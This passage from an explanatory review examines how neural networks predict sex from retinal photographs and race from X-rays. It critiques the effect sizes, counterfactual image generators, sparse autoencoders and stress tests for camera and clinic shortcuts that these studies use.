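| Length of the eye | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

The correlation with height disappears within each sex. It exists in the whole group only because men are taller and have lower scores, just as the networks that seemed to predict testosterone were mostly predicting sex. The correlation with eye length remains, but in men it is −0.12, so eye length accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in their scores. The correlation in men also did not persist once the team included the individual fundus measurements.

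*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* gives another example from the same people. Within each sex, the average index of smokers and non-smokers differed by 0.02 or less. With both sexes combined, smokers averaged 0.39 and non-smokers 0.57, a large difference on this scale, mostly because 69.5% of the men smoked and only 15.1% of the women did.

The 2026 paper also reports more feminine retinas in women with high blood pressure (0.68 against 0.63) and in women with diabetes (0.74 against 0.64), although only 27 women had diabetes. The researchers had expected the opposite, because female hormones are thought to protect against both conditions. When they split the women at age 50, they found the differences only in the older group. They suggest that women with high hormone levels might be protected until menopause and fall ill afterwards, but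 they did not measure hormones. They proposed this explanation after making 13 comparisons, and they warn about chance findings and call it hypothetical. In a regression that included age, smoking and both diseases, only sex was related to the index.

A more basic problem with calling a man's retina feminine because he scores 0.8 is that the index comes from a model that makes many mistakes. A high score in a man may only mean that the 42 measurements didn't capture whatever is typically male about his retina. The retinal age gap has the same weakness, since it is also a model's error interpreted as a fact about the person.

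Studies of children might show when the differences develop. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a 2026 paper by the Kagoshima team, followed 109 schoolchildren from age 8.5 to 11.5. The model's accuracy rose from 56.3% to 73.1%, and the paper mentions sex hormones as a possible reason. An earlier study by the same team found 63.2% accuracy at age 8.5, so results from groups this small can easily differ by several points.

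### From a network's map to the angle of the vessels

The Kagoshima team chose its measurements from what eye doctors already knew. Dieck and colleagues, most of them in Bonn and London, started with a network instead. They described their work in a letter replying to the first Kagoshima paper, under the same title. They trained the network on 70% of the UK Biobank photographs and tested it on 10%, where it was 82.9% accurate. This corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91 if the network's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. They attributed the difference from Google's 0.97 to the experimental set-up and Google's additional photographs.

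Their colleagues had offered many guesses about what Google's network used, including the distance between the disc and the fovea, choroid thickness, vessel shape and traces of mascara. One guess came from genetics. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches off one at random, so their retinas are a patchwork of two kinds of cell. Men have one X chromosome, so their retinas have no such patchwork.

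Women with Turner syndrome have only a single X chromosome, so their photographs can be used to test this idea. If the network relied on the patchwork, it should tend to classify them as male. Dieck and colleagues collected 36 photographs from people with the syndrome, and the network classified 33 as female. They rejected the idea, and a network that depended on the patchwork was very unlikely to produce this result. But they mention no photographs of men from the same source in their letter. A network that answered "female" for nearly everyone photographed there would also have scored 33 out of 36, so the test is weaker evidence that the network correctly recognised these women as female than it is against the patchwork idea.

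The team next made occlusion maps for 120 photographs, covering one part at a time with a grey square. The area around the disc gave a strong signal in 80% of them and the centre of the macula in about half. The researchers saw no structural difference between men's and women's maculas, so they considered whether the size or ovality of the two landmarks, or the distance between them, mattered. They drew boxes by hand around the disc and the fovea in 15,000 photographs. They then searched for the weighted sum of the boxes' positions, areas and distance apart that best separated men from women, but the two groups still largely overlapped.

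This rules out a strong cue in those measurements but not a weak one. Two bell curves with an effect size of 0.3 overlap by 88%, so a graph of them would also look like a failure to separate the groups. The Kagoshima team did find a difference in ovality.

The blood vessels were more promising. The researchers looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with a high score, and noticed the artery and vein that run down from the disc towards the temple. The angle between these and the lower vessels on the nose side was significantly correlated with sex. Other angles between the vessels varied with it, so the team tested people on the easiest one to see, between the upper and lower veins on the nose side. This angle tends to be narrow in women and wide in men.

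The letter gives no effect size for any of the angles, so it is hard to judge their usefulness. They fit the Kagoshima results, in which women's vessels also ran closer together. Both teams mention earlier work that found women's eyes are shaped more like a rugby ball, which could bring the vessels closer together. Dieck and colleagues stress that the network led them to the vessels, not this anatomical knowledge. However, the map pointed only to the area around the disc, and people had to find the angle.

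The two teams disagree about colour. Dieck and colleagues found no difference, which they attribute to how they prepared the photographs. They subtracted a blurred copy from each one, which brings out the vessels but evens out the colours. Networks trained on the original and the prepared photographs gave rather different predictions, which the team takes as a sign that colour carries information about sex. Yet the network was still right 82.9% of the time with most of the colour differences removed, while colour accounted for most of the predictive power of the Kagoshima regression. So there are probably several partly separate cues, and different models can use different ones.

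### Fourteen hypotheses tested twice

In their earlier study of healthy eyes, Delavari and colleagues at the University of British Columbia formalized the step from network to measurement. They trained a network to predict sex using photographs from a public collection and Vancouver General Hospital, and it reached AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on the two test sets. They then examined heat maps, along with photographs that software had altered so that the network would classify them as more male or more female. The vessels and the disc seemed more prominent in men, and the team turned these two impressions into 14 measurable hypotheses.

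They first tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, without correcting for the number of tests. They then tested nine on another 400 photographs, this time with a correction, and five passed.

| Difference between men and women | d, 100 photographs | d, 400 photographs | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching points of the vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
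| Brightness of the ring around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 |
| Total length of the vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| Vessel area, upper temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| Area of the disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.177 |
| Vessel area, lower temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.404 |
| Vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.416 |
| Vessel area, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.416 |

The second test was essential, since every effect shrank and four almost vanished. This is normal after a small first test. With 50 men and 50 women, a difference can reach p = 0.05 only if its effect size in that sample is at least 0.33. A true difference of 0.27 reaches that threshold only when the sample happens to exaggerate it, and some differences that don't exist reach it too. If the team had stopped after 100 photographs, it would have reported that men have 15% more vessel branches, but the difference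 was 5% in the 400 photographs.

The correction, known as Benjamini–Hochberg, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts each one:

corrected p = p × (number of tests) / (rank)

The vessel area on the upper temple side had an uncorrected p-value of about 0.027, the fifth smallest of nine, so its corrected value is 0.027 × 9/5, or just under 0.05. The published p-values fit one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. That is defensible because the team had stated the directions in advance. With two-sided tests, the corrected p-values for total length and for vessel area on the upper temple side would be about 0.09 and 0.10, and only three of the five findings would remain significant.

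The preprint *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 400 photographs came from only 297 people. The test treats the photographs as independent, but a person's two eyes resemble each other, so the photographs contain less evidence than photographs of 400 people would. If the correlation between photographs of the same person is 0.7, only the p-values for branching points and number of branches stay below 0.05, even with one-sided tests. A smaller problem is that the article names the vessel area in the macula among the nine hypotheses that passed the first round, but the second table lists the vessel area of the whole retina instead.

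The five findings are also fewer than five separate cues, because branching points, branches, total length and vessel area all measure how much of the vessel network the software traced, so they rise and fall together. Software traces more fine branches in a sharper photograph, and the study does not report whether the men's photographs were sharper.

The ring around the disc is also darker in men, by about 3 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. This separate finding is probably the most convincing one, because the Kagoshima team found the same thing with different methods and in different people. Some healthy eyes have a crescent of pigment or thin tissue beside the disc, and these crescents might have explained the difference. When Delavari and colleagues excluded all photographs with such features, the effect size fell from 0.24 to 0.20 and the p-value rose to 0.053. They reasonably attribute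 most of the change in the p-value to the smaller sample.

The preprint claims that these differences "represent those that are used by the CNN model" because the hypotheses came from the network alone. This does not follow, because in the second test the team measured photographs, not the network's responses to them. The network might rely on colour near the disc and ignore the number of branches.

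### Training people to tell the difference

If these features are real, people should be able to learn them. Dieck and colleagues set up an online quiz that explained the angle between the veins and other visible signs. Participants practised on 50 photographs with feedback and then classified 50 more without it. They were right 54% of the time on average, which is significantly better than guessing but of little practical use. Taking the participants' answers together raised the accuracy to 58%. Ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. (The letter puts the number of participants at 210 but divides them into 30 ophthalmologists and 190 others, which makes 220.)

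The best participants scored around 70%, but this could have been luck rather than talent, because chance makes scores on a 50-question test vary widely. If all 210 people had the same 54% chance of being right on each photograph, three or four would still be expected to score 70% or more.

Delavari and colleagues had more success training 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had no experience with fundus photographs. Each participant saw 100 pairs of these photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and picked the man's. They then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the new features and 50 practice pairs with feedback, and repeated the task.

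| Share of pairs correct | Ophthalmologists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 52.0% |
| During practice, with feedback | 74.3% | 80.2% |
| After training | 65.9% | 66.2% |

Both groups went from guessing to being right about two thirds of the time. The article reports an effect size of 2.64 for the ophthalmologists, which measures how much their scores improved relative to how much they varied from person to person. The effect sizes of the retinal features themselves are much smaller, at 0.19 to 0.30.

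Choosing between two photographs is easier than classifying one, so the 66% is a smaller improvement on the online quiz's 54% than it seems. An AUC measures the share of correct choices between a man and a woman, so 66% is comparable to an AUC of 0.66, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 61% on single photographs. An AUC of 0.66 is not far below the 0.73 that the team's own network reached on the Vancouver photographs. In an article from the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, Ipek Oruç, who led the study, says the shortfall from 100% shows that there are more differences to discover.

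The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage before or after training. The researchers compare this with sorting day-old chicks by sex, which seemed to require years of practice until psychologists explained one simple feature to beginners, who then did as well as professionals. Finding the rule may be harder than learning to apply it.

It is less clear that people learned the features in the presentation. The study had no group that practised with feedback but without the explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from feedback alone. The size of the improvement is another reason for doubt. Even if the five features were fully independent, someone who measured each one perfectly would choose correctly only about 65% of the time, or about 61% if the four vessel measurements count as one cue. People judging by eye scored 66%, so they may also have picked up other cues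 from the practice pairs, or the differences may have been larger in the photographs they saw.

### How many weak differences would it take?

These estimates rest on a formula that connects effect sizes with AUCs. Suppose a measurement follows bell curves of equal width in men and women, with averages that are d standard deviations apart. If we pick one person from each group at random, the difference between their measurements is d on average, with a standard deviation of √2. The probability that the difference has the expected direction is the AUC:

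AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For d = 0.3, about the largest effect in the Vancouver verification test, the AUC is Φ(0.21), or 0.58. An AUC of 0.97 would require a d of 2.66. That is larger than the height difference between the men and women of Kumejima, who averaged 163.7 and 151.1 cm, a d of about 2.1.

A network could reach an effect size of 2.66 by adding up many small differences between men and women. If k features each have an effect size of d and vary independently within each sex, the difference between the average sums for men and women grows in proportion to k, but the spread within each sex grows in proportion to √k. The combined effect size is therefore d × √k.

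| AUC | Combined d needed | Features with d = 0.3 | Features with d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 (Kagoshima regression) | 1.09 | 14 | 30 |
| 0.93 (Korot and colleagues) | 2.09 | 49 | 109 |
| 0.97 (Google) | 2.66 | 79 | 177 |

So 79 independent features of the size found in Vancouver would be enough to match Google's result. This would also explain why doctors never noticed a difference, since nobody can add up 79 faint cues by eye.

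But the calculation only shows that this is possible, and independence is a demanding assumption. Suppose every feature has an effect size of 0.3 and every pair has a correlation of 0.1 within each sex, in the direction that makes them partly redundant. Then the combined effect size can't exceed 0.3/√0.1, or 0.95, however many features the network adds, and the AUC can't exceed 0.75. Reaching an AUC of 0.97 with these features would require a correlation below about 0.013. Other patterns of correlation do less harm, and some help, but measurements from one eye are unlikely to be as independent as the table assumes.

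The Kumejima results support the same conclusion. If the study's 42 measurements had been independent, with effect sizes of 0.3, the AUC would have been about 0.92, but it was 0.80. Adding more measurements of the same kind would probably not raise it to 0.97. Networks may use a few much stronger cues that nobody has thought to measure, such as a fine texture or a relationship between distant parts of the image. The true effect sizes of the known features may also be larger than the published ones, because errors in tracing vessels or outlining a disc widen the spread within each group, which lowers the measured effect size.

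## Generated images that change the prediction

A counterfactual image is a generated version of a scan, altered so that the model's prediction changes. Comparing it with the original can reveal a property of the retina that nobody had thought to measure. When a model predicts sex, a heat map can only mark the optic disc, but an altered photograph might show the same disc with a paler rim. If the score for "male" has risen from 0.3 to 0.7, the colour of the rim becomes the leading candidate for what the model is using.

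The Vancouver team used altered photographs in this way, together with heat maps, to form its 14 hypotheses about vessels and discs. But a generator can change many things in an image at once, and people tend to notice the most striking one. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google, tried to separate the changes in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*.

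### From a classifier to a set of controls

They first trained a classifier on 119,092 UK Biobank photographs of 62,631 people, largely repeating the 2018 procedure. The AUC was 0.94 for sex, 0.78 for systolic pressure above 140 mmHg and 0.71 for smoking. Lang and colleagues say they applied the method only to classifiers with an AUC above roughly 0.8, well above the figure for smoking, because there is little point in illustrating a signal the network has barely learned.

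Next they trained an image generator called StylEx. An encoder turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and the generator rebuilds the photograph from the list. A further network, the discriminator, learns to tell rebuilt photographs from real ones, while the generator learns to fool it. An ordinary generator of this kind could leave out the faint signs of sex, since a retina without them still looks like a retina. The team therefore gave the generator a loss with three parts:

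loss = L_adv + 0.1 × L_rec + 0.1 × L_cls

L_adv falls when the discriminator mistakes the copy for a real photograph, and L_rec falls when the copy resembles the original. L_cls compares the classifier's predictions for the two. If p is the probability of "male" for the original and q the probability for the copy,

L_cls = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is 0.09 when p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, and zero when the predictions agree. So the generator has to reproduce whatever the classifier responds to, even where a person would see no difference.

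The third step was to find which parts of the generator affect the prediction. StylEx has 5,952 internal settings, each of which works like a slider on the image. The team discarded the first 2,048 because they tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes. They moved each of the others up and down by four standard deviations on 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's score changed by more than 0.15. A setting passed if this happened in roughly 10% of the images in both classes, or 20% in one class, and the score moved in a consistent direction. Six settings passed for the classifier that predicts sex.

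Finally, the team showed the results to a panel. The panel for retinal photographs had eight members, including two ophthalmologists, two machine-learning engineers, and specialists in epidemiology and in how people use technology. They watched animations of five photographs at a time, which showed how the photographs and the predictions changed as one slider moved. The clinicians described what they saw, and then the whole panel discussed why it might be connected with the trait.

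### What changed in the retina

| Prediction | What changes as the score rises | Sliders that passed | Sliders the panel examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | Retinal veins widen | 3 | 1 |
| Systolic pressure above 140 mmHg | Arterioles (small arteries) narrow | 4 | 1 |
| Male sex | Vessels of the choroid become more visible | 6 | 1 |

Eye doctors already knew of the first two associations. The generated images are clearly more informative than the 2018 heat maps, which highlighted the vessels for both traits but did not show that veins widen with one and arterioles narrow with the other.

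These rediscoveries are weaker evidence for the method than they seem. The panel did not have time to discuss every slider, so one expert chose which to include, partly by whether the change was easy to see and looked physiologically plausible. That favours signs doctors already know. The panel also knew which trait they were looking at, unlike the doctors who rated Google's heat maps in 2018.

The result for sex was less expected. As the score for "male" rose, the large vessels of the choroid showed through more clearly on the nose side, the temple side and below. The panel said earlier research had suggested the opposite. It suspected that the dataset was responsible, perhaps because short-sightedness or the pigment at the back of the eye differed between the men and women in UK Biobank. Short-sighted eyes tend to be longer, with thinner layers at the back, and lighter pigment hides less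 of what lies behind it. Either could make the choroid more visible in one sex in this dataset, even if the same difference isn't found between men and women everywhere.

The conflict with earlier work may be smaller than the panel thought. The hand measurements from Kagoshima show a similar pattern. The men's photographs were redder, and that team also suggested that choroidal vessels were showing through. The men there had longer eyes, which fits the panel's suspicion about short-sightedness. Lang and colleagues are also inconsistent. Later in the paper they say that more pigment in the retina and choroid raises the score for "female", which is probably the same slider moved the other way, and that this adds to existing evidence of sex differences in the choroid.

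So the classifier responds to a change that a doctor can see and name, but nobody knows why that property is correlated with sex in these photographs. Data about the participants might explain the correlation, though more animations would not. Yamashita and colleagues mention an earlier network, trained partly on UK Biobank data, that estimated refraction (the strength of glasses a person needs) from fundus photographs with an average error of 0.56 dioptres. The photographs therefore contain information about short-sightedness, and researchers have the records to match men and women for it. If they retrained the classifier on matched groups and the choroid slider no longer changed the prediction, short-sightedness would be the likely cause.

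The team ran this kind of check for other traits by giving the classifiers extra outputs for age and sex. In photographs of the front of the eye, one slider thickened the eyeliner, which raised the scores for both low haemoglobin and "female". Women have low haemoglobin more often than men, so eyeliner probably helped the classifier only because it is a sign of sex. The retinal sex classifier's only extra output was age, so the same check could not detect short-sightedness or pigmentation.

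### Collarbones on a chest X-ray

The same paper includes a classifier that uses a chest X-ray to predict whether the patient is recorded as Black, with an AUC of 0.96 on images from a Boston hospital. One slider moved the collarbones in the generated images, and the score for "Black" fell when they sat higher relative to the tops of the lungs.

The panel first considered how the X-rays were taken. Portable bedside machines tend to make the collarbones appear higher. Black patients are in hospital more often, so the panel expected them to have more portable images, but in that case high collarbones should have raised the score. The dataset's records at least partly resolved this contradiction, because portable images made up a smaller share of the X-rays of Black patients (68.9%) than of white patients (75.9%).

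This explanation is right about the direction, and it came from counting X-rays by type, which no generated image could have supplied. But it can't explain much on its own, because knowing only whether each X-ray was portable would distinguish Black from white patients with an AUC of just 0.535, where 0.5 is chance.

### Counterfactuals from diffusion models

The University of Tübingen group that earlier built the BagNet for predicting sex uses a different kind of generator. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) applied it to diabetic retinopathy, where doctors can judge whether the altered images make sense.

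To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to a photograph in 1,000 small steps until only noise is left, and the model learns to undo the steps. It can then start from pure noise and generate an image of a retina that isn't any real person's. To alter a particular patient's photograph, the researchers add noise for only half of the steps, so that the general layout survives. At each step of removing the noise, they push the image towards a higher score for the target class, such as "diseased", and towards the original photograph.

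The classifier's gradient, the slopes that also produce gradient heat maps, pushes the image towards the target. With an ordinary classifier this often fails, because slight changes to many pixels can reverse the prediction while the picture looks the same. The team therefore trained a second, "robust" classifier on images altered in this way until such changes had less effect on it. Its gradients produced visible lesions, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on normal and diseased eyes, was 74.4%, compared with 80.7% for the ordinary classifier. (Plain accuracy was 90.0% and 92.4% respectively, but always answering "normal" would have scored about 89.5%, the share of test photographs that counted as normal.) The final version uses the robust classifier's gradient, adjusted to stay close to the direction of the ordinary classifier's gradient.

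This compromise produces better images but makes it harder to tell what they explain. The ordinary classifier may be more accurate because it uses patterns that the robust one has learned to ignore, and the altered images would then probably leave those patterns out. This hardly matters for retinopathy, because its lesions are already well known, but when the classifiers predict sex, the missing patterns might be the ones researchers are looking for.

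To test the images, the team showed six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers sets of three photographs and asked them to find the generated one. They were right 36.3% of the time, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, though they easily spotted images made by an older method. Five ophthalmologists then graded 20 real and 20 generated photographs as healthy or diseased, and were right for 81% of the real ones and 78% of the generated ones. The second test somewhat overstates the method's performance, because the team chose generated images that had already fooled most of the participants in the first test.

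How much of the picture changes depends on how strongly the researchers push the generated image towards the original. At a strength of 0.7, 27% of the attempts to turn a diseased eye into a healthy one failed to change the prediction, compared with 6% at 0.3. At 0.2, the lesions disappeared completely, but the paths of the blood vessels changed too. A doctor can recognise the missing lesions as the relevant difference and be suspicious of the other changes, but nobody could sort the changes this way if the model were predicting sex. However, Ilanchezian and colleagues point out that some of the altered vessels looked straighter, which might reflect a real effect of the disease.

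The generator rarely produced the large haemorrhages of advanced retinopathy, which were scarce in the training data. In OCT scans, it filled in the cavities left by disease but did not restore the normal thickness of the layers, and ophthalmologists picked out the supposedly healthy scans 66.7% of the time. The images don't show whether the classifier ignored thickness or the generator was unable to change it.

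Other researchers have generated OCT scans that change with age and sex. *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning* describes a generator that shows one person's retina decades older or younger. The changes it produces in several layers, including the nerve fibres and the light-sensitive cells, agree with known effects of ageing. But fewer than 5% of the UK Biobank participants had a second scan, and it came only two to four years after the first, so the researchers could not compare a predicted scan with the same eye decades later.

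### Edits with side effects

Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026), in *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, measured how often an edit alters more than it should. They worked with 43,165 OCT scans from patients with age-related macular degeneration and used three methods to change the signs of disease to match a written description. The edited scan should still have been recognisable as the same eye, and the patient's sex should not have changed.

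They trained one network to judge whether two scans show the same eye and another to predict sex. To allow for the second network's own mistakes, they counted only the cases in which it gave the same answer for two real scans of an eye, and then calculated

sex agreement = (edited scans with the same predicted sex as the original) / (all scans counted)

As the edits became stronger, agreement fell for both sex and identity. The method that did worst adds noise to the original scan and then removes it, as the Tübingen method does. When the researchers tuned it only for realism and success at changing the disease, four clinically trained readers judged the edited scan to be from a different eye more often than from the same one. Gentler settings preserved identity better with little loss of realism.

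The sex classifier was weak, with an F1-score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.71, so traces of the editing may have caused some of its changed predictions. An edit meant to change sex could also alter the thickness of the retina or the pattern of vessels simply because the generator can't reliably keep them constant, and a panel might then report the accidental change as the sign of sex.

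One remedy is to train the generator to keep patient attributes and camera effects separate. Müller, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models*, did this for fundus photographs by storing the two in different parts of the model's internal description, so researchers can change one while holding the other fixed. This only helps with effects that have labels, so an unrecorded difference in how clinics took the photographs could still be stored with the patient attributes.

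A prediction can also change without any visible change to the image. *RetinaGuard* (2025) describes software that hides a person's age in a fundus photograph to protect privacy. The software increased the average error in predicted age by 4.9 years, compared with 0.3 years for simple blurring. The edited photographs still had a structural similarity of 0.948 to real ones, where 1 means identical. A StylEx slider could visibly widen the veins while also adding a pattern too faint to see, and the score might change because of the pattern rather than the veins. To rule this out, researchers could widen the veins with ordinary image-editing software and check whether the classifier's score still changes.

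### Features inside the model

An older technique starts from a meaningless image instead of a patient's scan and adjusts its pixels until one of the network's outputs, such as "female", is as high as possible. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports trying this on chest X-ray networks, including classifiers of sex. The images were mostly abstract and impossible to interpret, even though the networks had moderate to high accuracy. Radiologists already know some signs of sex in chest X-rays, so an unreadable image is not evidence that a network relies on unknown ones.

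Sparse autoencoders are a newer approach. A foundation model describes each scan with a long list of numbers, x, and a single number in the list seldom corresponds to one recognisable thing. As *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) sets out for microscope slides, the autoencoder converts the list into a longer one, h, and then rebuilds the original from it:

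h = ReLU(W x + b)

rebuilt x = h₁f₁ + h₂f₂ + h₃f₃ + …

W and b are weights that the program learns, and each f is a fixed pattern of numbers representing one feature. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt list and the total size of the h values, so most h values are zero for any given scan. To interpret feature 7, a researcher collects the scans with the highest h₇ and looks for what they have in common. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also changes a feature inside the model to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

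Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied sparse autoencoders to foundation models for medical images. The autoencoders reconstructed the models' image representations with an R² of up to 0.94. Ten features recovered up to 87.8% of the models' performance on prediction tasks, and the researchers used a language model to name the features.

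That percentage is the closest these studies come to measuring how much of a model's performance a short list of features explains, but it is a best case and depends on whether performance is measured from zero or from chance. Suppose the full model had an AUC of 0.90 and the ten features reached 87.8% of this, or 0.79. Guessing gives 0.50, so the features would account for 0.29 of the 0.40 above chance, or about 73%. A feature can also be useful for prediction without anyone being able to name it reliably. According to the pathology paper, the training does not guarantee features that a person can interpret.

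Interpreting the features would be the hard part of learning how a model predicts sex from retinal photographs. If a feature responds to a faint difference in shade, a doctor looking at the 20 photographs with the highest values will not see what they have in common, and a language model asked to name the feature may give a plausible but wrong answer. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders found known anatomical structures in ecological images without anyone labelling them first, but leaves new discoveries to future work.

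### How much of the accuracy the visible changes explain

Lang and colleagues did not measure how much of their classifier's AUC of 0.94 for sex depends on the choroid, or on all six sliders together. This can't be worked out from how StylEx selects its sliders, because the selection is based on how strongly the classifier's output changes when a feature is altered and doesn't account for how much men and women differ in that feature. The Tübingen team did not calculate such a share for retinopathy either.

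The slider that changes the prediction most when moved can contribute less to the average gap between men's and women's scores. Suppose that moving slider A by one standard deviation changes the log-odds for "male" by 1, and moving slider B by the same amount changes them by 0.3. At four standard deviations, the changes are 4 and 1.2, which makes A look far more important. But if men and women differ by 0.05 standard deviations in A and by one standard deviation in B, A contributes 0.05 to the average gap and B contributes 0.3. Four standard deviations is also an extreme shift, since in a bell curve fewer than one photograph in 10,000 lies that far from the average.

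A direct measurement would be to set the choroid slider to the same value in every test photograph and record how far the AUC falls. The baseline should be the AUC on the generator's unaltered copies rather than on the original photographs, because copying alone can lose information. Retraining the classifier on the edited photographs would then show whether other features can make up the loss.

*Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports a test of a convolutional network that edits chest X-rays to remove signs of sex. A separate classifier could still identify sex almost perfectly from the edited images, with an AUC of about 1.00, however strongly the researchers applied the edit.

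If the retinal classifier's scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC of 0.94 corresponds to an effect size of about 2.19. The squared effect sizes of independent features add up to the square of that total, about 4.8. The largest colour difference in the Kagoshima photographs, the share of red beside the disc, had an effect size of about 1.0 and may partly reflect the same choroidal vessels. If the choroid slider were that strong and independent of everything else, it would account for about a fifth of the total. By this rough calculation, removing it would lower the AUC only from 0.94 to about 0.92, and most of what the classifier uses to predict sex would remain unidentified.

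## Stress tests for traces of camera, clinic and population

The generated images left most of the evidence used to predict sex unidentified, and some of it may not come from the eye. A scan also carries traces of the machine, its settings, the operator and the kind of clinic that ordered it. If these differ between groups of patients, a network can distinguish the groups without any anatomical sign. Stress tests remove one of these differences or hold it constant, then measure how much accuracy remains.

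### How equipment and clinics leave traces

In a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, and the beam then passes from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. A network can therefore learn something about how ill a patient is from the view alone. *RoentMod* (2026) lists other such cues, including the small markers that label the patient's left side and devices such as pacemakers and tubes.

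Disease detectors have relied on shortcuts like these. According to *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023), Zech and colleagues found that models predicted pneumonia by recognising where an X-ray came from, and some models for COVID-19 did the same. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) mentions models that identified collapsed lungs by detecting chest drains. Doctors insert these drains as treatment, so such a model finds patients who already have a diagnosis and may miss the untreated ones.

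As in the earlier example of a clinic with two cameras, a random split of one dataset can't expose such a cue. How much accuracy it provides depends on how unevenly it is spread between the groups. For a cue that is either present or absent,

AUC = 0.5 + (p₁ − p₂)/2

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups that have the cue, p₁ being the larger.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared racial groups at two American hospitals, one in Boston and one at Stanford. About 75% of the Black patients in the test data came from Boston, compared with only 23% of the Asian patients. A network that recognised only the hospital would distinguish these two groups with an AUC of 0.76, so the team analysed each hospital separately.

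Sex is much harder to predict this way, because men and women usually attend the same clinics. If women make up 60% of the patients at one clinic and 50% at another of the same size, recognising the clinic gives an AUC of only 0.55. A single cue could reach Google's AUC of 0.97 only if the shares of men and women who have it differed by 94 percentage points.

But some technical cues vary with the patient instead of the clinic. For instance, if an operator increases the exposure for larger patients, the brightness of each image contains information about body size, even in a clinic with one machine.

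### Race predicted from X-rays and CT scans

The most extensive stress tests concern race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Black, white or Asian). They define race as a social, political and legal category, so there is no reason to expect a single anatomical sign of it.

The chest X-rays came from 53,073 patients in Boston, 65,400 at Stanford and 90,518 at Emory University in Atlanta. AUCs ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 on held-out images from the same collection, and from 0.91 to 0.98 when the team trained a network on one collection and tested it on another. For chest CT, where the networks only had to distinguish Black from white patients, the AUC was 0.96 internally and 0.87 and 0.90 on two outside collections. The AUC was 0.81 for mammograms and 0.91 for X-rays of the neck.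 For hand X-rays, the article gives both 0.87 and 0.91.

The researchers then tested factors that might explain how the models predicted race. In some tests they tried to predict race from a factor alone. In others they kept the image but removed the factor or held it constant.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Body size | Images, within groups of similar body mass index | 0.92–0.99 |
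| Disease | Disease labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Disease | Only X-rays labelled "no finding" | 0.91–0.95 |
| Disease | Training on data with equal disease distribution | 0.75 |
| Breast density and age | These two facts alone | 0.61 |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest pixels dimmed | 0.95–0.96 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size | All of these facts, no image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Fine detail | Images reduced to 160 × 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
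| Image quality | Noise added to the test images | 0.74–0.80 |
| Image quality | Blurred test images | 0.64–0.72 |
| Regions marked by heat maps | Those regions covered | 0.67 or more |

The tests without an image are weaker than they look, because the records contain only one body mass index and 14 yes-or-no labels per patient, while an X-ray shows where the patient carries fat and how advanced a disease is. The 0.55 therefore rules out body mass index as the main cue, but not body shape. The results for X-rays with no finding are better evidence against disease as the cue. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, reports that this network was trained on 35,307 such images and tested on 18,362 others.

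The AUC of 0.75 after training on data with equal disease distribution is hard to reconcile with this, and the article lists the figure without discussing it. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so the network may have had too few to learn from. If so, training on an equally small but unbalanced sample should also give an AUC of about 0.75.

Age, sex, disease and body size together identified Black patients at Emory with an AUC of only 0.65, compared with 0.99 for the network. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these AUCs correspond to effect sizes of about 0.54 and 3.3. The squared effect sizes of independent cues add up, so the recorded facts would account for about 3% of what the network used. The rest could still come from many unrecorded cues combined, and Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of features might be partly responsible.

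The test for bone density also leaves room for doubt. The team capped pixel brightness at 60%, which flattens dense bone but leaves the outlines of bones and their fainter parts, and they concede that bone may have remained visible. Lang and colleagues found that making the ribs, shoulder blades and other bones more conspicuous in generated chest X-rays raised their classifier's score for "Black". Both results can be right if bone is one of several cues and a retrained network can use the others instead.

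### Images that radiologists could no longer recognise

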